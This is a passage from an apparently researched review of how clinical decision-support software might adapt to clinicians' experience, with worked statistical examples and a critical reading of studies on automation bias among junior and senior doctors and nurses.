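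The tablet automatically pages rapid-response nurses while the floor nurse is still working through the checks, and they decide whether to come. The designers chose this because floor nurses are sometimes reluctant to call the team. To keep the floor nurse in control, they required the tablet to show when it had sent a page. On arrival, the rapid-response nurse can take over the same tablet, with the findings so far on it. Yuan and colleagues say rapid-response nurses should get more options, to match their authority, but they list this only as a requirement and describe no separate screen for it.

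The physician doesn't need a screen during the call. The floor nurse reads out a short summary and goes through a standard list of items, which the hospital's physicians approved so they could decide quickly over the phone.

The design was not supposed to ask nurses to make diagnostic decisions on their own, but it showed them a ranked list of diagnoses, and in the test each nurse decided on a likely one. In practice, the system restricted only the action that followed.

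Four evaluators, three of them nurses with rapid-response experience, found 83 usability problems in the prototype, including that staff might not know what the colours meant. After the developers had fixed the serious problems, ten floor nurses with a median of 23 years' experience tried the system on simulated cases. They got their answers from a researcher in the room. They completed all 30 sessions in an average of 111 seconds, against a target of under five minutes. The test shows that experienced nurses could use the tablet quickly, but it did not measure whether the advice was right, how a new nurse would manage, or whether rapid-response nurses and physicians got what they needed.

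### Letting the user choose the depth

Progressive disclosure is another way to avoid the problem of estimating skill. The tool shows a short summary first and gives more detail only when the user asks. In an example from *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a program that predicts pneumonia first displays a summary saying it found a pneumonia-like pattern in the fever, cough and chest X-ray, then shows the specific evidence for each.

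Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, first tried a design that showed everything at once, then adopted progressive disclosure. Their software predicts a patient's future diagnoses from past ones. In an online study, 41 health workers, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors, estimated a patient's risk of a heart attack, saw the software's advice and estimated again. They did this for two similar patients, once with an explanation and once without.

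The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The median weight was 0.12 without an explanation and 0.33 with one. Since the advice was always 100%, someone who began at 40% would end at about 47% without the explanation and 60% with it.

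The same people found the explanation crowded, slow to interpret and full of diagnostic codes, and one wrote that they liked the extra information in theory but hadn't understood it. The explanation still influenced them, and Panigutti and colleagues see a risk of automation bias in this. All the advice in the study was correct, so it can't show whether the explanation would also have pushed people towards a wrong answer.

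The redesigned interface has five steps, and the doctor can stop at any of them:

1. A card for each patient shows the name and the risk of a heart attack, with high-risk patients highlighted.
2. "Discover more" opens the patient's basic details.
3. "Get the explanation" gives a sentence naming the diseases that counted most and when staff diagnosed them.
4. "Show symptoms" places those diagnoses on a timeline as coloured dots.
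5. A last screen shows the full history, and the codes appear only when the doctor moves the mouse over a dot.

Steps 3 to 5 present much the same reasoning in different forms. For one patient, the software's rule included a code for narrowed heart arteries with a value above 0.375. The program translated this as "diagnosed at least once in the last two visits". The wording is slightly less precise than the rule because the program rounds each threshold to a nearby value that can be put in plain words, but most clinicians would surely accept the difference.

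Only ten members of the project team checked the new version, and they judged it easier to use than the old one. They had no medical background, so they could assess the layout but not whether clinicians would make better decisions with it.

Progressive disclosure relies on users knowing when they need more information. A trainee who has misunderstood the summary and is content with it won't click further, so the first screen has to contain whatever no user should miss. Several participants had wanted to know how reliable the software was, but none of the five steps, as Panigutti and colleagues describe them, gives that information.

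On Jung and colleagues' ventilator screens, by contrast, the first level appears beside the recommendation and shows how certain the software is, using a traffic light with a percentage and a label. It also warns the user if an input measurement is highly unusual. A second level shows which measurements were available, which counted most, and a simplified rule that approximates the calculation.

Both professions liked the first level. On the second, the doctors chose the fullest list of measurements, with values and times, and the nurses chose the shortest. But the nurses wanted the warning to give the exact value that had triggered it, and they wanted to correct it if it was wrong, while the doctors thought the value unimportant there. Nurses would usually be the ones to check the sensor, so the difference may reflect their tasks more than how much detail they like. Each group had four people,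 and the doctors had already worked on the project, so the difference could also be due to chance or familiarity.

The four doctors rejected the simplified rule altogether because they feared that users with little expertise would learn false or unvalidated rules from it. The researchers therefore never showed it to the nurses. The doctors' argument is a good one, and it counts against the common assumption that simpler explanations are safer for novices. But the nurses were hardly novices, and the doctors ended up deciding what they would see.

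### A worked example: a possible brain haemorrhage at night

This example, including its numbers and screens, is invented. At 2 a.m. a radiographer takes a CT scan of a patient's head, and software flags a possible haemorrhage (bleed). The software flags 90% of scans that show a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other scans unflagged (its specificity). In this hospital, 10% of head scans show a bleed.

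Out of 1,000 scans, 100 show a bleed and 900 don't. The software flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900, which is 45.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are true is 90 ÷ 135, or 67%. The share of unflagged scans that are clear is 855 ÷ 865, or 99%. Written with probabilities instead of counts, the calculation for the flags is:

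(0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 = 0.67

Only 67% of the software's flags are right, though a user who hears "95% specificity" may think that a flag is 95% certain. The 67% depends on how common bleeds are. If the hospital began scanning people more freely and only 2% of scans showed a bleed, the software would produce 18 true flags and 49 false ones per 1,000 scans, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

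The 99% also needs careful interpretation because it is an average over everyone who has a scan. Suppose a junior doctor examines someone with a sudden, violent headache and a stiff neck and estimates a 50% chance of a bleed before the scan. The software may not have information about the headache. If it works equally well on such patients, about one in ten of those it leaves unflagged would still have a bleed (50 out of 525).

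In a sensible design, all three members of staff would see the same opening lines, with different content below them: "Possible bleed, left side of the brain. No radiologist has checked this yet. About 2 in 3 flags are right. Less reliable if the patient moved or has metal in the head." The last sentence is an example; a real product would list the failure conditions its maker had established.

| User | Further information | Next steps offered |
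| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiographer | The marked area; whether the images are blurred or miss part of the head | Repeat a poor scan if department rules allow; phone the radiologist on call; tell the doctor before the patient leaves |
| Nurse | The latest checks of alertness and pupils, and when the next are due; whether a doctor has seen the flag | Repeat the checks now; call the doctor; ask before giving the next dose of a blood-thinning drug |
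| Junior doctor | The marked area beside any earlier scan; blood-thinning drugs and clotting results; how the 2 in 3 changes with the patient's symptoms | Ask for an urgent reading; call the senior on duty; review the blood-thinning drugs |

The tool can get everything this table needs from the user's login. Each user could also open the further information listed for the other two, so a nurse could see the marked area without asking for it. The user's experience would affect only the optional detail, such as a short explanation of why the proportion of true flags changes. A separate choice is whether the doctor should look at the scan and commit to an opinion before the flag appears.

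### What should stay the same for everyone?

Every user should see the same finding, uncertainty and known failure conditions. A nurse who sees "bleed detected" without the warning about movement will pass on a firmer message than the software supports, and the doctor who gets the call may never see the original. The failure conditions are especially useful to the staff usually ranked lowest, who may know whether one applies. In the CT example, the radiographer saw the patient move, and the nurse may know about the metal plate from an old operation.

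Different wording can cause confusion even when the meaning is the same. "Misses 1 bleed in 10" and "99% of unflagged scans are clear" both describe the software in the example correctly, but if the nurse sees one and the doctor sees the other, they will seem to have been using different tools. Showing amber to one person and 67% to another could cause the same problem. A language model that rewrites the message for each reader may also drop a caution or strengthen a "possible" without anyone having chosen this. The common lines should therefore be fixed text that the model can't change, so that it can reword only the detail below them.

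The common lines add a little text to every screen, which some users resent. The intensive care nurses asked for an interface that took up as little space as possible, and the Finnish staff ignored messages unrelated to their work. But the intensive care nurses also valued the certainty and the input warning, which belong in the common lines.

Researchers do not seem to have tested directly what happens when colleagues see conflicting versions of the same advice. Yuan and colleagues describe a closely related problem, in which a floor nurse phones a physician about a patient in trouble and the two often expect different things from the conversation. The physician may lose confidence in the nursing staff, and nurses may then put off the next call. If the nurse's screen shows "urgent" and the doctor's shows "uncertain", the tool creates that mismatch, and a doctor who trusts their screen will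 probably conclude that the nurse exaggerated. At night, when the two may speak only by phone, neither can see the other's screen. The bedside system reduced this risk at handover by giving the rapid-response nurse the floor nurse's tablet, with one record of what had been found and done. Software on separate screens could do much the same with a time stamp on each message and a button that shows what a colleague sees.

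Showing everyone the same message can also mislead a team. If the radiographer, the nurse and the junior doctor all accept the flag, it may seem that three people have confirmed the bleed, when all three have read the output of one program. Each screen could show whether anyone has examined the images independently. In the example, the radiologist is the first to do so.

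## Does adapting to experience lead to better decisions?

Most of the adaptive designs described so far are based on what clinicians said they wanted. To learn whether adapting to experience improves decisions, researchers have to compare versions of a tool. If they replace an old tool with a new one that shows juniors and seniors different screens, and both groups do better, the new tool may be better for reasons unrelated to adaptation. One of its two screens might have served everyone.

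### What would count as evidence

A proper test tries every version of the tool with every group, so some juniors use the screen designed for seniors and some seniors use the one designed for juniors. Adapting is worthwhile only if the best version differs between the groups. In this invented example, a hospital compares its plain tool with two new versions, one that gives full reasons and one that gives short ones. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

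| | Plain tool | Full reasons | Short reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juniors | 74 | 80 | 72 |
| Seniors | 82 | 84 | 88 |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 78 | 82 | 80 |

An adaptive tool would give juniors the full reasons and seniors the short ones, for an average of 84. That is six points better than the plain tool, but the hospital could have had four of the six by giving everyone the full reasons. The benefit of adapting is the remainder:

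gain from adapting = average when each group gets its own best version − average when everyone gets the best single version = 84 − 82 = 2 points

Now suppose the seniors would have scored 90 with the full reasons instead of 84. The adaptive tool would still beat the plain one by six points, so a trial comparing only those two would show the same benefit. But the tool would be giving seniors the worse screen, and showing everyone the full reasons would give an average score of 85.

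The gain also depends on identifying users correctly. In the first example, a junior who gets the seniors' screen loses eight points, and a senior who gets the juniors' screen loses four. If the software misidentifies a third of each group, the average falls by two points, which cancels the gain. An error rate that high is possible, because a login reveals little about experience and language models guess it unreliably.

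Detecting a gain from adapting to experience takes many participants. In a study with two versions of the decision support and two levels of experience, each of the four averages is based on a quarter of the participants. Researchers therefore need about four times as many participants to show that the two groups respond differently to the versions as they need to show an overall effect of the same size. Most studies of clinicians and decision support have far too few participants to detect such a difference.

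Juniors can benefit more than seniors from the same tool, so a bigger benefit for juniors is not in itself a reason to adapt it. OncoVision is software that analyses mammograms (breast X-rays) together with clinical data. In *OncoVision* (2025), junior radiologists' average confidence rose from 0.75–0.79 out of 1 without the software to 0.88–0.91 with it. Seniors rose from 0.88 to about 0.92, and experts hardly changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but they all used the same tool and no group lost confidence, so the result gives no reason to show them different things. Confidence is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because a radiologist can become more confident in a wrong answer.

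### Matching the form to the user's skill

An experiment with nurses comes closer to a proper test, although it sorted them by skill at reading graphs instead of years in the job. Febretti, Sousa and colleagues (2014), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, randomly assigned 60 registered nurses to four versions of software for planning the care of dying patients. One version gave no advice. The other three suggested the same changes to the care plan, such as adding a treatment for pain. The first of these used only text, while the second added a table and the third a graph of how the patient's symptoms had changed since admission and how they would probably develop with and without better treatment.

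Each nurse adjusted the plans of two simulated patients and then took a graph-reading test. Febretti and colleagues calculated the percentage of the appropriate actions that each nurse carried out per minute. Nurses with any form of advice carried out more of these actions than nurses without it, and overall results were similar for the three forms.

Differences appeared when the researchers looked at the test scores. Among nurses who saw the graph, those who read graphs well also scored higher on the main measure. The rank correlation was 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. This is unlikely to be chance, because the result (p = 0.003) remains significant after the usual correction for the eight such correlations that Febretti and colleagues calculated. Weak graph readers did best with the text and strong ones with the graph, the pattern that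 would justify adapting.

That pattern comes from very few nurses, however. Only eight of the 60 counted as strong graph readers and 16 as weak ones, so each version had on average two strong readers and four weak ones. The text and graph versions also differed in content, because only the graph showed the trend. Strong readers may have benefited from the extra information, and might have done as well with a sentence describing the trend.

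The measure is a doubtful guide to good decisions because a nurse who carries out half of the appropriate actions in five minutes scores 10, while one who carries out 90% of them in ten minutes scores 9. Every suggestion in the experiment was appropriate, so a nurse could also score very well by accepting them without thinking. The researchers disclosed that one of them was president of the company that owned the software.

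Two of the same researchers, Yao and Dunn Lopez, later worked on the larger trial, in which matching the format to nurses' test scores did not help. Strong readers no longer did better with the graph in that trial, so text was at least as good for both groups. On that evidence, a hospital should give everyone the text without testing them, though the exploratory results by skill concerned speed more than the quality of care.

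### Does more explanation help?

The usual proposal for juniors is software that explains more. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested how much explanation helps, with 28 clinicians who had one to 31 years of experience. Seventeen were radiologists, five were oncologists and the rest had other roles in diagnosing breast cancer, such as surgery. They classified ten breast images at each stage as healthy, benign or malignant, first without help and then with software that explained more each time.

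| What the software showed | Clinicians' accuracy (estimate from the statistical model) |
| --- | --- |
| Its classification only | 73.6% |
| Also a probability for each of the three classes | 74.1% |
| Also the estimated location of any tumour | 66.3% |
| Also which parts of that location were more and less certain | 66.8% |

Clinicians were more accurate with any version of the software than without it, but about seven points less accurate with the two fullest explanations than with the classification alone. At the last stage they also took longer, agreed with the software less and found its suggestions harder to understand. Their trust in the suggestions did not differ significantly between the four versions.

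These results don't establish that explanations do harm, because everyone saw the versions in the same order. The fullest explanations came after 30 or 40 other images, when people may have been tired or bored. Any difference in difficulty between the sets of images would also look like an effect of the explanations.

At the third stage, clinicians agreed with the software about as often as at the first stage, yet were right less often. A marked area on the image may have made wrong suggestions look convincing. Or the software may have made more mistakes on those ten images, so the same rate of agreement would lead to more errors.

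Rezaeian and colleagues found no significant link between clinicians' experience and their accuracy, trust or agreement. Junior and senior clinicians did about equally well on average across the versions of the system. Juniors could still have done best with one version and seniors with another, with the differences cancelling out. The researchers do not report a test of that, and with 28 people they would have had little chance of detecting it.

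People respond differently to explanations. In an experiment with ten sonographers, some estimated the age of a pregnancy less accurately with explanations than without. Designers can use this variation only if the software can predict who will benefit, and years of experience may be a poor predictor. Until someone finds a better one, progressive disclosure for everybody is probably the safer choice.

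### Juniors and seniors at the same screen

People with different experience may also use the same screen differently, which would be a form of adaptation that needs no programming. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports the best-known example, a Chinese system called AICare. It shows a patient's risk as a line across successive visits, beside a list of the measurements that counted most and a short summary written by a language model. The user can also compare the patient with others.

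Sixteen clinicians from kidney medicine and obstetrics, including two nurses, two medical students and an intern, each judged ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same data. For patients with kidney failure, they estimated the risk of death within a year, and for women carrying more than one baby, the risk of giving birth too early.

Their average workload rating fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100 with AICare, and their confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the 16, all from one kidney department. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, or from 25 to 29 correct judgements out of 40, but the difference was not statistically significant.

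The five seniors improved from 14 correct judgements out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors fell from 11 out of 15 to nine. A drop of two judgements is far too small to show that the tool harmed juniors, but the results don't show that it helped them either.

The researchers also used recordings of 12 clinicians to count their actions on the screen. Seniors hovered over points on the risk line to read the values more than three times as often as juniors, and moved between the past trend and the current measurements about four times as often. Seniors took slightly longer per case with AICare than without it (132 seconds against 114) and juniors took less time (75 against 111), but neither difference was significant. The researchers concluded that seniors questioned the software, while juniors used it to structure their own analysis.

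This conclusion rests on three participants labelled as juniors, the same three whose accuracy fell, and the label is doubtful. The researchers define juniors as people with up to five years' experience, but their list of participants shows only one such person in that department, so at least two of the three had six years or more. These two may have been the department's nurses, who had 11 to 15 years each. If so, the comparison mixes the effects of profession and experience, and an adaptive tool built on it would treat experienced nurses as beginners.

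Even if the difference between juniors and seniors is real, less interaction could mean several things:

- The screen worked. A junior who can see at once that a patient's risk is climbing has less need to search, and would naturally finish sooner.
- The junior accepted the answer. The researchers themselves worry about this, and warn that an easy tool may lead juniors to treat its output as a verified conclusion.
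- The seniors were finding their way around. Many of them had used AI less than the juniors had, and some of their hovering may have been exploration of an unfamiliar screen.

A count of mouse movements doesn't show whether people who interacted less also accepted more of the wrong predictions. The researchers could have checked this, because they deliberately included cases in which the software was wrong, but they did not report results separately for those cases.

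One incident suggests that quick users might miss errors in the written summary. A chief physician noticed that the summary listed digestive disease as a concern although its recorded value was zero. She caught the mistake because she compared the summary with the data. Someone who read only the summary, and found it clear and helpful, would have had no reason to doubt it.

Rising confidence without rising accuracy is a concern, because a trainee who feels surer and less burdened may well stop checking earlier. Across all seven juniors, confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.7, just short of statistical significance, and workload fell significantly. Calling AICare a scaffold doesn't remove this concern, since a scaffold supports a learner's reasoning and is then withdrawn, while AICare showed everyone the same support throughout. The researchers say they plan to build a version that guides novices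 and lets experts check quickly. They could test this adaptive tool by giving both the novice and expert versions to both groups.

### A firmer tone for juniors

Researchers in Lisbon built and tested a tool that adapts its tone to clinicians' experience. *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (Calisto, 2023) describes an experiment in which 52 clinicians compared a conventional software agent for breast imaging with one that adjusted how assertive its tone was. The abstract of Calisto's doctoral thesis, published in Instituto Superior Técnico's *Prova de Doutoramento do aluno Francisco Maria Galamba Ferrari Calisto* (2024), calls the two tones "suggestive" and "imposing". Juniors got the imposing tone and seniors the suggestive one. Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*.

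Calisto reports that clinicians diagnosed patients faster and more accurately with the new agent, and that novices gained most. They also trusted it more. This is the most direct claim that adapting to experience improves decisions, and the sample of 52 clinicians is large for this field.

But Calisto describes a comparison between the adaptive agent and a conventional one, which can't isolate the effect of adapting. Neither his summary nor the thesis abstract gives results for juniors who heard the suggestive tone or seniors who heard the assertive one, so neither shows that both tones were tested at each level of experience. If a firm, clear message is better for everyone, juniors would improve with it and the hospital would have no reason to speak differently to seniors. Calisto also writes of adapting explanations, so tone may not account for all of the improvement.

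The AICare paper cites the Lisbon work as showing that juniors benefit from assertive guidance while experts prefer suggestive support. Benefit and preference are different outcomes, so experts might dislike an assertive tone and still make better decisions with it. The doctors in Pavia, for example, liked some explanations but still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

A more serious worry is that an assertive tone may help juniors when the advice is right and harm them when it is wrong. They cannot tell from the tone whether the advice is right.

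Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, so that when a clinician and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right. The software is right in 85% of cases, a junior working alone in 70% and a senior in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the junior and the software disagree 360 times. The software is right in 255 of these and the junior in 105. Suppose also that a firmer tone from the software persuades people to accept its answer in an extra 20% of disagreements, whether or not it is right.

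| Per 1,000 cases | Extra correct decisions | Extra errors | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior, software right 85% of the time | 51 | 21 | +30 |
| Senior, software right 85% of the time | 17 | 27 | −10 |
| Junior, software right 60% of the time | 36 | 56 | −20 |
| Senior, software right 60% of the time | 12 | 72 | −60 |

The net change follows a simple rule:

net change = number of cases × extra share of disagreements in which the user gives way × (software's accuracy − user's accuracy)

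The first two rows are the best argument for the Lisbon design. The software is better than the junior and worse than the senior, so pushing helps the junior but not the senior. The third row shows how much this depends on the software staying better than the junior. It might do worse on blurred scans, unusual patients or a new machine, and the junior is badly placed to notice when it has stopped being reliable.

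Even the favourable first row includes 21 patients whom the junior would have diagnosed correctly without the push. An experiment that used only correct advice would count the 51 and miss the 21. So would one that reported a single overall accuracy figure without showing how often the software had been wrong.

The calculation assumes that a firm tone is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. That could be too pessimistic, since a junior who has seen clear evidence against the advice may resist it, or too optimistic for someone tired and alone. To test this, researchers would need to vary the tone, the user's experience and whether the advice is correct, and measure how often people give way in each of the eight combinations. Of the experiments described here, only the Lisbon one varied the tone, and neither of Calisto's accounts separates cases in which the agent was right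 from those in which it was wrong.

The objection is weaker when the message is firm about the next step instead of the diagnosis. An overloaded junior nurse in the Australian interviews asked for a clear direction, and a message such as "Call the senior doctor now" gives one. If the alarm is false, the result is an unnecessary phone call. Saying "No bleed" just as firmly is far more dangerous, because it may persuade a junior to stop looking. Designers could therefore word safe actions directly for users at every level, and word findings according to how certain the software is. A junior and a senior discussing a scan by phone would then also see the same finding in the same words, which may not happen with the Lisbon approach.

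## Do less experienced doctors follow wrong advice more often?

In most experiments, less experienced doctors follow wrong advice more often, though the difference ranges from very large to almost nothing. Senior doctors also follow a good deal of wrong advice. Less experienced doctors often gain the most from right advice too, so whether a tool helps them depends on how often it is right. Few studies measure enough to show whether it does help.

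### The mammography experiment

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system, though the researchers controlled its suggestions. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

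| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same. When they were wrong, the average inexperienced reader rated two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the average very experienced reader five or six. The very experienced readers had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

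Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high. Inexperienced readers scored 4.0 for this bias, significantly more than moderately experienced (2.4) and very experienced readers (1.2). Following a suggestion that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy for a healthy woman, and following one that is too low can mean missing a cancer.

The experiment shows that readers at every level can be swayed, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. It included only five very experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists might check suggestions more carefully when a real patient is involved, and less carefully when the system is rarely wrong.

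### What the percentages mean for a real tool

A hospital choosing a tool wants to know how accurate its staff will be overall, which depends on how often the tool is right. If r is the share of right advice, then:

accuracy = r × (accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

Inexperienced readers were correct 79.7% of the time when the tool was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, as in the last 40 mammograms, their overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or 62%.

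| Share of right suggestions | Inexperienced readers | Very experienced readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 70% | 62% | 71% |
| 90% | 74% | 79% |
| 100% | 80% | 82% |

The gap between inexperienced and very experienced readers shrinks from 14 points to 3 as the tool improves, so an overall score for a good tool would hide how few of its errors inexperienced readers catch. If the tool is right 90% of the time, it gives 100 wrong suggestions per 1,000 mammograms. Inexperienced readers would go wrong on about 80 of those, and very experienced readers on about 55.

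The formula treats the two accuracies as fixed, but they may not be. Readers who see an error in one case out of ten instead of three may trust the tool more and catch a smaller share of its errors. Both the 74% and the 79% would then be too high.

### Why an unaided baseline matters

None of these figures shows whether the tool helps, because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones and not with unaided reading. Suppose the inexperienced readers would have scored 70% alone. A tool that is right 70% of the time would lower their score to 62%, and one that is right 90% of the time would raise it to 74%. If they would have scored only 55% alone, both tools would help. The tool breaks even when:

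share of right advice = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

An inexperienced reader who scores 70% alone would need a tool that is right 84% of the time to score as well with it as alone, since (70 − 19.8) ÷ (79.7 − 19.8) ≈ 0.84. A very experienced reader who scores 80% alone would need a tool that is right 94% of the time, because right advice would add only about two points.

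Both unaided scores are invented, and real ones could be much lower because matching an exact BI-RADS category is hard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian radiology residents working without help chose the same category as two experts in only 46.6% of readings.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) did measure unaided accuracy in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students, who had to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. Confusing the last two leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics that children don't need. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities for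 each diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system but were made up by one of the researchers. The highest probability was for the right diagnosis in 18 photographs and for a wrong one in three.

Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The next table shows accuracy without and with the advice for each of the two kinds of photograph.

| Clinical experience | 18 photographs with right advice | 3 photographs with wrong advice |
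| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical students (73) | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years (74) | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 41% to 25% on the three photographs where it was given. In the second round, participants scored 58 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice (25% against 83%), but the photographs with wrong advice were also harder. Participants had already scored 26 points lower on them without any help. Harder images may also explain part of the gap in the mammography experiment, though nobody can tell how much without unaided readings.

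Wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' performance by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this group was not misled, based on a ratio where values above 1 mean that the advice misled people. The ratio was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for the next group and 0.9 for the most experienced.

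For the whole sample, the ratio matches the number of right answers that participants dropped after seeing wrong advice (174) divided by the number they kept (148). If the ratio was calculated the same way for each group, a value of 0.9 means that the most experienced doctors dropped nine right answers for every ten they kept, or 47% of them. Students dropped 58%. By this measure, experience helped a little, but the most experienced doctors still lost more points than the students because they started with more right answers.

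The least experienced doctors gained 17 points from right advice and lost 16 from wrong advice. With photographs like these, the tool would help them overall if it was right more than about 48% of the time (16 ÷ 33). The most experienced would need it to be right more than 56% of the time. Both figures are far below the 86% that the researchers simulated, but the losses were measured on only three photographs. Some of the gain could also be practice, because everyone had seen all the photographs minutes earlier and no group judged them a second time without advice.

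Comparing clinicians' performance with and without software can also show the harm done when the software fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, against 71% when they read the same cases unaided. These were working screening readers, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, though the researchers had deliberately included far more software errors than usual.

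### Early and late in training

The clearest difference between junior and senior trainees comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents in Turkey were given 15 invented breast cases. Ten residents were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. The cases were written reports without images, drafted by a language model and checked by two radiologists. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates that residents saw were deliberately wrong, differing from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

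Early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening in a year, in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. In the cancer cases, early residents chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 with a correct estimate, but only 12 times out of 25 when the estimate was too low and therefore falsely reassuring.

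The advanced residents lost almost nothing to wrong advice, while the very experienced mammogram readers lost 37 points. The difference in tasks may explain this. A written report already describes the lump, so a doctor who knows what the description implies can see that a low risk doesn't fit. A reader looking at a mammogram has to find and describe the lump first, and a suggestion may influence what they see. If so, experience would protect less when users have to find the evidence against the advice in an image, as they usually do with radiology software, than when that evidence is already written down.

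The early residents partly noticed when the estimates were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the estimates fell from 4 when the estimates were right to 3 when they were wrong. For advanced residents, it fell from 5 to 1. Across both groups, when residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite seeing a wrong estimate, 19.4% of their next steps still followed the estimate.

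Dusunceli Atman and colleagues count every answer that matches a wrong estimate as automation bias, but nobody judged the cases without an estimate, so some of these answers may be errors that the residents would have made anyway. Lack of skill clearly played a part, because early residents chose the right BI-RADS group in only 44% of cancer cases even with a right estimate. The study also can't separate years of training from practice with breast images, since everyone in the advanced group had done the rotation. This matters for software that adapts to experience, because a hospital could record rotations fairly easily and they might be more informative than a job title.

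The most dramatic figure comes from an autism study and depends on four decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and medical students to each read the records of four real children and decide whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined relevant behaviours in the text and suggested a diagnosis.

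| | Software right | Software wrong | No software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 correct | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 22 |

The researchers found a significant difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong suggestions (p = 0.031). But a trainee who guessed at random would also get four cases in a row wrong one time in 16. Only two of the children's records carried wrong suggestions, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one of them stating that the child, called River in the study, had autism. Both trainees who saw the software's wrong suggestion for River got the case wrong, as did two of the four fully trained clinicians. Without the software, three of four trainees got the case right, but neither of two trained clinicians did. Experience can hardly explain that result, which shows how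 erratic results from such small groups are.

Trainees' confidence is a little more informative because it draws on all 40 of their decisions. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 0.70 without the software and 1.15 with it, while their correct decisions fell from 13 of 20 to 11 of 20.

### Wrong answers from a language model

Experiments with language models have so far shown that wrong answers mislead doctors, but they provide less evidence about which doctors are most at risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For three of the cases, one group received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically serious mistakes. That group reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions.

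The course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The researchers randomised doctors to right or wrong advice. Comparing juniors with seniors would need a trial designed for that purpose.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often than others did. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided.

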